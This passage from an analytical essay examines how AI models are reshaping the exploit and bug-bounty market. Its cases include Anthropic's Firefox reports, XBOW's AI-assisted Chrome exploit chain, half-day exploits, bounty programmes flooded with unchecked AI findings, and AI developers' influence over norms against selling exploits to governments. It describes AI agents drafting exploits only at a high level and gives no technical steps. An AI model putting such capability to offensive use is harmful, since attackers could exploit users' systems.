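where G is the cost of generating reports, V the cost of checking them, N the number of reports and s the share that describe genuine vulnerabilities. AI has sharply reduced G for each report, but a large N also pushes up V.

In early 2026, Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports that Opus 4.6 had produced on the Firefox browser. Of these, 22 were vulnerabilities, a share s of about 0.2. If an expert costs $100 to $250 an hour and takes half an hour to two hours to check each report, checking all 112 would cost $5,600 to $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 per vulnerability. The hours and wages are illustrative, but at these rates checking can cost as much as the AI or more.

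Exploits were harder to produce. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to exploit Firefox flaws with the same model. The model produced two crude exploits, which worked only in a test version with some of the browser's protections removed.

Pesoli and colleagues therefore expect the market to separate into layers instead of collapsing. Unchecked reports should lose value, while reports with proof, tests and a proposed fix should gain it. Reliable exploit chains should remain a separate and expensive product, because governments pay for secrecy and reliability as well as for the flaw. The paper forecasts prices but deliberately leaves out supply and demand in the private market. Two of its three authors also work for Bynario, a start-up that sells AI bug-finding, although the paper's argument does little to promote cheap reports.

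### Six days to break Chrome

In August 2026, the security company XBOW used GPT-5.6 Sol to build the kind of exploit that was expected to stay expensive. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) describes a chain of three previously unknown Chrome flaws that ran an attacker's code on a Windows computer as soon as the user opened a web page. Google fixed the flaws and paid XBOW $250,000, its top reward for a single report.

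One researcher, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, built the chain with AI agents between 2 and 7 August. The agents searched Chrome's source code, tested ideas and wrote first drafts of the exploit. People chose the targets, challenged the agents' results and decided which pieces to combine. XBOW put the AI charges for the six days at about $40,000.

Dolan-Gavitt wrote that a chain like this would have taken four people six to nine months before language models. XBOW's first attempt with AI took two months, and the six-day version benefited from what the company had learned since January. *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes how another AI-assisted team, at Calif, spent three months of part-time work on a Chrome chain of five flaws, which earned $117,000 in bounties. In May, Calif had needed only five days to get past a new Mac memory protection that Apple had spent five years developing. That team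 of three had Mythos Preview, according to 程 (2026) in *AI批量轰炸苹果bug赏金计划，审核团队已下线*. The time varies greatly with the target and the preparation, but skilled people with good models are clearly much faster than they were.

Productivity gains from AI can offset a partial boycott. In the supply and demand model, if half of all sellers refuse and the others become twice as productive, supply doesn't change. Four people working for six months put in about 500 working days, roughly 80 times the six days Dolan-Gavitt spent. That ratio is too high an estimate of the productivity gain because it ignores his preparation and the agents' work. But even if AI makes skilled exploit developers only ten times as productive, nine in ten of them would have to refuse just to keep supply where it was.

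Greater productivity should also lower prices. With the lower supply elasticity of 0.2 and a demand elasticity of 0.3, doubling what sellers can offer at any given price would increase sales by 52 per cent and cut the price by three-quarters. Crowdfense's offer of up to $3 million for a Chrome exploit dates from 2024, so it can't show whether prices have begun to fall.

XBOW's chain doesn't refute Pesoli and colleagues, because a government would also have wanted stealth, exclusive rights and reliability across versions. Still, the most skilled part of the work has become much cheaper. XBOW accepted a reward from Google that was about a twelfth of Crowdfense's advertised maximum. A company that sells security testing gets valuable publicity from such a reward and would risk its reputation by dealing with a broker, so XBOW's choice is a good example of commercial interest supporting a norm.

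### Half-days

One version of XBOW's chain almost failed because Google already knew about one of the flaws. XBOW had others ready and replaced it. A seller who had promised a government an exclusive exploit might not have recovered so easily.

d'Antoine (2026), in *Introducing the Half-Day*, gives this problem a name. She runs Margin Research, a company that studies the market for offensive tools. A half-day is an exploit for a flaw that the product's maker doesn't know about, in software that AI models examine so heavily that someone else will probably find the flaw soon. It works as well as any other zero-day at first, but the buyer has to assume it won't last. She expects buyers to use exploits faster and sellers to automate their work, and thinks the days of the exquisite handmade exploit are numbered.

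Software makers are fixing more flaws. Google (2026) listed 370 security fixes in one Chrome update in July, and Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April. SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying that AI now drafts fixes for most of Chrome's vulnerabilities. Many of these bugs would never have led to a usable exploit, so the counts don't measure how quickly government stockpiles are shrinking. But they make d'Antoine's assumption about popular software plausible.

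Sellers can expect less from staged payments when exploits are patched sooner. Under the terms described earlier, a seller facing a 50 per cent chance of a patch each month gets only 69 per cent of the agreed price on average. Buyers will presumably also offer less for an exploit that won't last.

Total spending might not fall. If exploits last six months instead of two years, an agency needs four times as many new ones, or 400 a year, to keep a stock of 200. Refusals also hurt a buyer more when it constantly needs new exploits. If half the supply disappears, this agency's stock falls to about 114 within a year, compared with 161 in the earlier example, where exploits lasted two years. So AI strengthens a boycott by shortening the life of existing exploits, but weakens it by making the remaining sellers more productive.

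The half-day also changes the old excuse that someone else would sell the exploit anyway. Someone else is now more likely to find a flaw in Chrome, but the finder may well be Google's own AI, and then nobody can use the exploit for long. The excuse is more plausible for routers and industrial systems whose makers rarely look for flaws. Offensive buyers will probably turn to these targets more often, as they were already doing before the latest models.

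### Bounty programmes with too many reports

Apple did not pause its bug bounty programme, though d'Antoine cites a recently announced pause as evidence of the strain on defenders. In June, it limited how many reports one researcher could have open at once, according to *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* (Ticong, 2026). Researchers who reached the limit reportedly had to wait 30 days, though they could ask for a higher one. The programme still offered up to $2 million for the most sophisticated exploit chains, and more than $5 million with bonuses.

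A separate rule may have added to the confusion. Apple's guidelines allow it to stop processing someone's reports for 180 days if they keep sending ineligible ones, such as flaws that an AI suggested and nobody checked. Even then, Apple will look at a report that clearly demonstrates the problem.

Other programmes did close, at least partly. In October, Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*. Google said that many automated submissions were invalid. The software company Nextcloud paused its programme in April, and in July GitHub cut its public rewards sharply and set up a separate route for invited researchers. In the first three weeks of 2026, curl's founder received 20 reports, none of which described a real vulnerability.

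Such limits also block good reports. MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) reports that Bynario used ChatGPT to find more than 50 flaws in Apple's Mac software in three weeks. One exploit could give an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac, but Bynario couldn't report it because it had reached Apple's submission limit. Apple contacted Bynario after the Financial Times took up the story. When Calif's researchers got past the Mac's memory protection, two of them drove to Apple's headquarters and delivered a 55-page report by hand.

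A closed or overloaded programme makes it harder to refuse offensive buyers, especially for newcomers whom nobody at Apple knows. Most people in this position will probably keep the flaw to themselves or publish it. But a broker who answers within a day will appeal to someone who has waited a month just to submit a report.

Invitations and high rewards for complete exploit chains protect programmes from bad reports and suit established experts. Brokers want these experts most, so the change supports the norm among the people who matter most to it. It does little for talented beginners who haven't yet decided whether to report bugs to programmes or sell exploits to brokers.

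### Fewer people to persuade

D'Antoine says that many of the best offensive researchers now work for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, where they help train models in skills that used to belong to individuals. She doubts that a lone hacker can still make a living from a single high-value exploit. Part of the influence over the supply of exploits has therefore passed from a few thousand scattered experts to perhaps a dozen AI developers.

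Experts outside those companies may respond by sharing less. IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* predicts that they will discuss their best techniques in private groups, because anything they publish can end up in a model that anyone can use. This concern would be a new reason to withhold offensive research, and experts also benefit from withholding it because a secret technique keeps working for longer. Newcomers and smaller defenders would then have less to learn from, and the developers who employ experts would gain a further advantage.

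A norm is easier to keep in several ways when there are so few developers. The public knows who they are, their staff can protest, and one decision by a developer covers all its customers. Developers can also enforce conditions that an exploit seller can only write into a contract. Pesoli and colleagues report that OpenAI, for example, checks the identity of people who want its most permissive hacking models, and has approved thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams.

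An AI developer that doesn't follow the norm against offensive work matters far more than a single exploit seller, because one strong model can serve every buyer. Suppose five developers can build such a model, and each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the norm, independently of the others. The chance that all five keep it is 59 per cent, and with ten developers it is 35 per cent. In reality, developers watch one another closely, so one company's restraint could encourage the rest, but a single release could also lead them all to abandon the norm.

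Governments can also target companies more easily when there are only a few of them, as Anthropic found when it refused the Pentagon's terms. A norm among developers in one country doesn't bind developers in another, although Moonshot's decision shows that a Chinese developer may adopt a version of it.

If the leading developer refuses a buyer, the buyer has to wait only about as long as it takes a developer that doesn't refuse to catch up. Mythos Preview was only four or five months ahead of GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. Individual experts cannot extend that lead by turning down brokers, but those who work for the leading developer can affect how it uses the lead. Several thousand Google employees changed one contract in 2018. A much smaller group of security specialists might have as much influence over who gets the next model first, because a developer would struggle to replace them.
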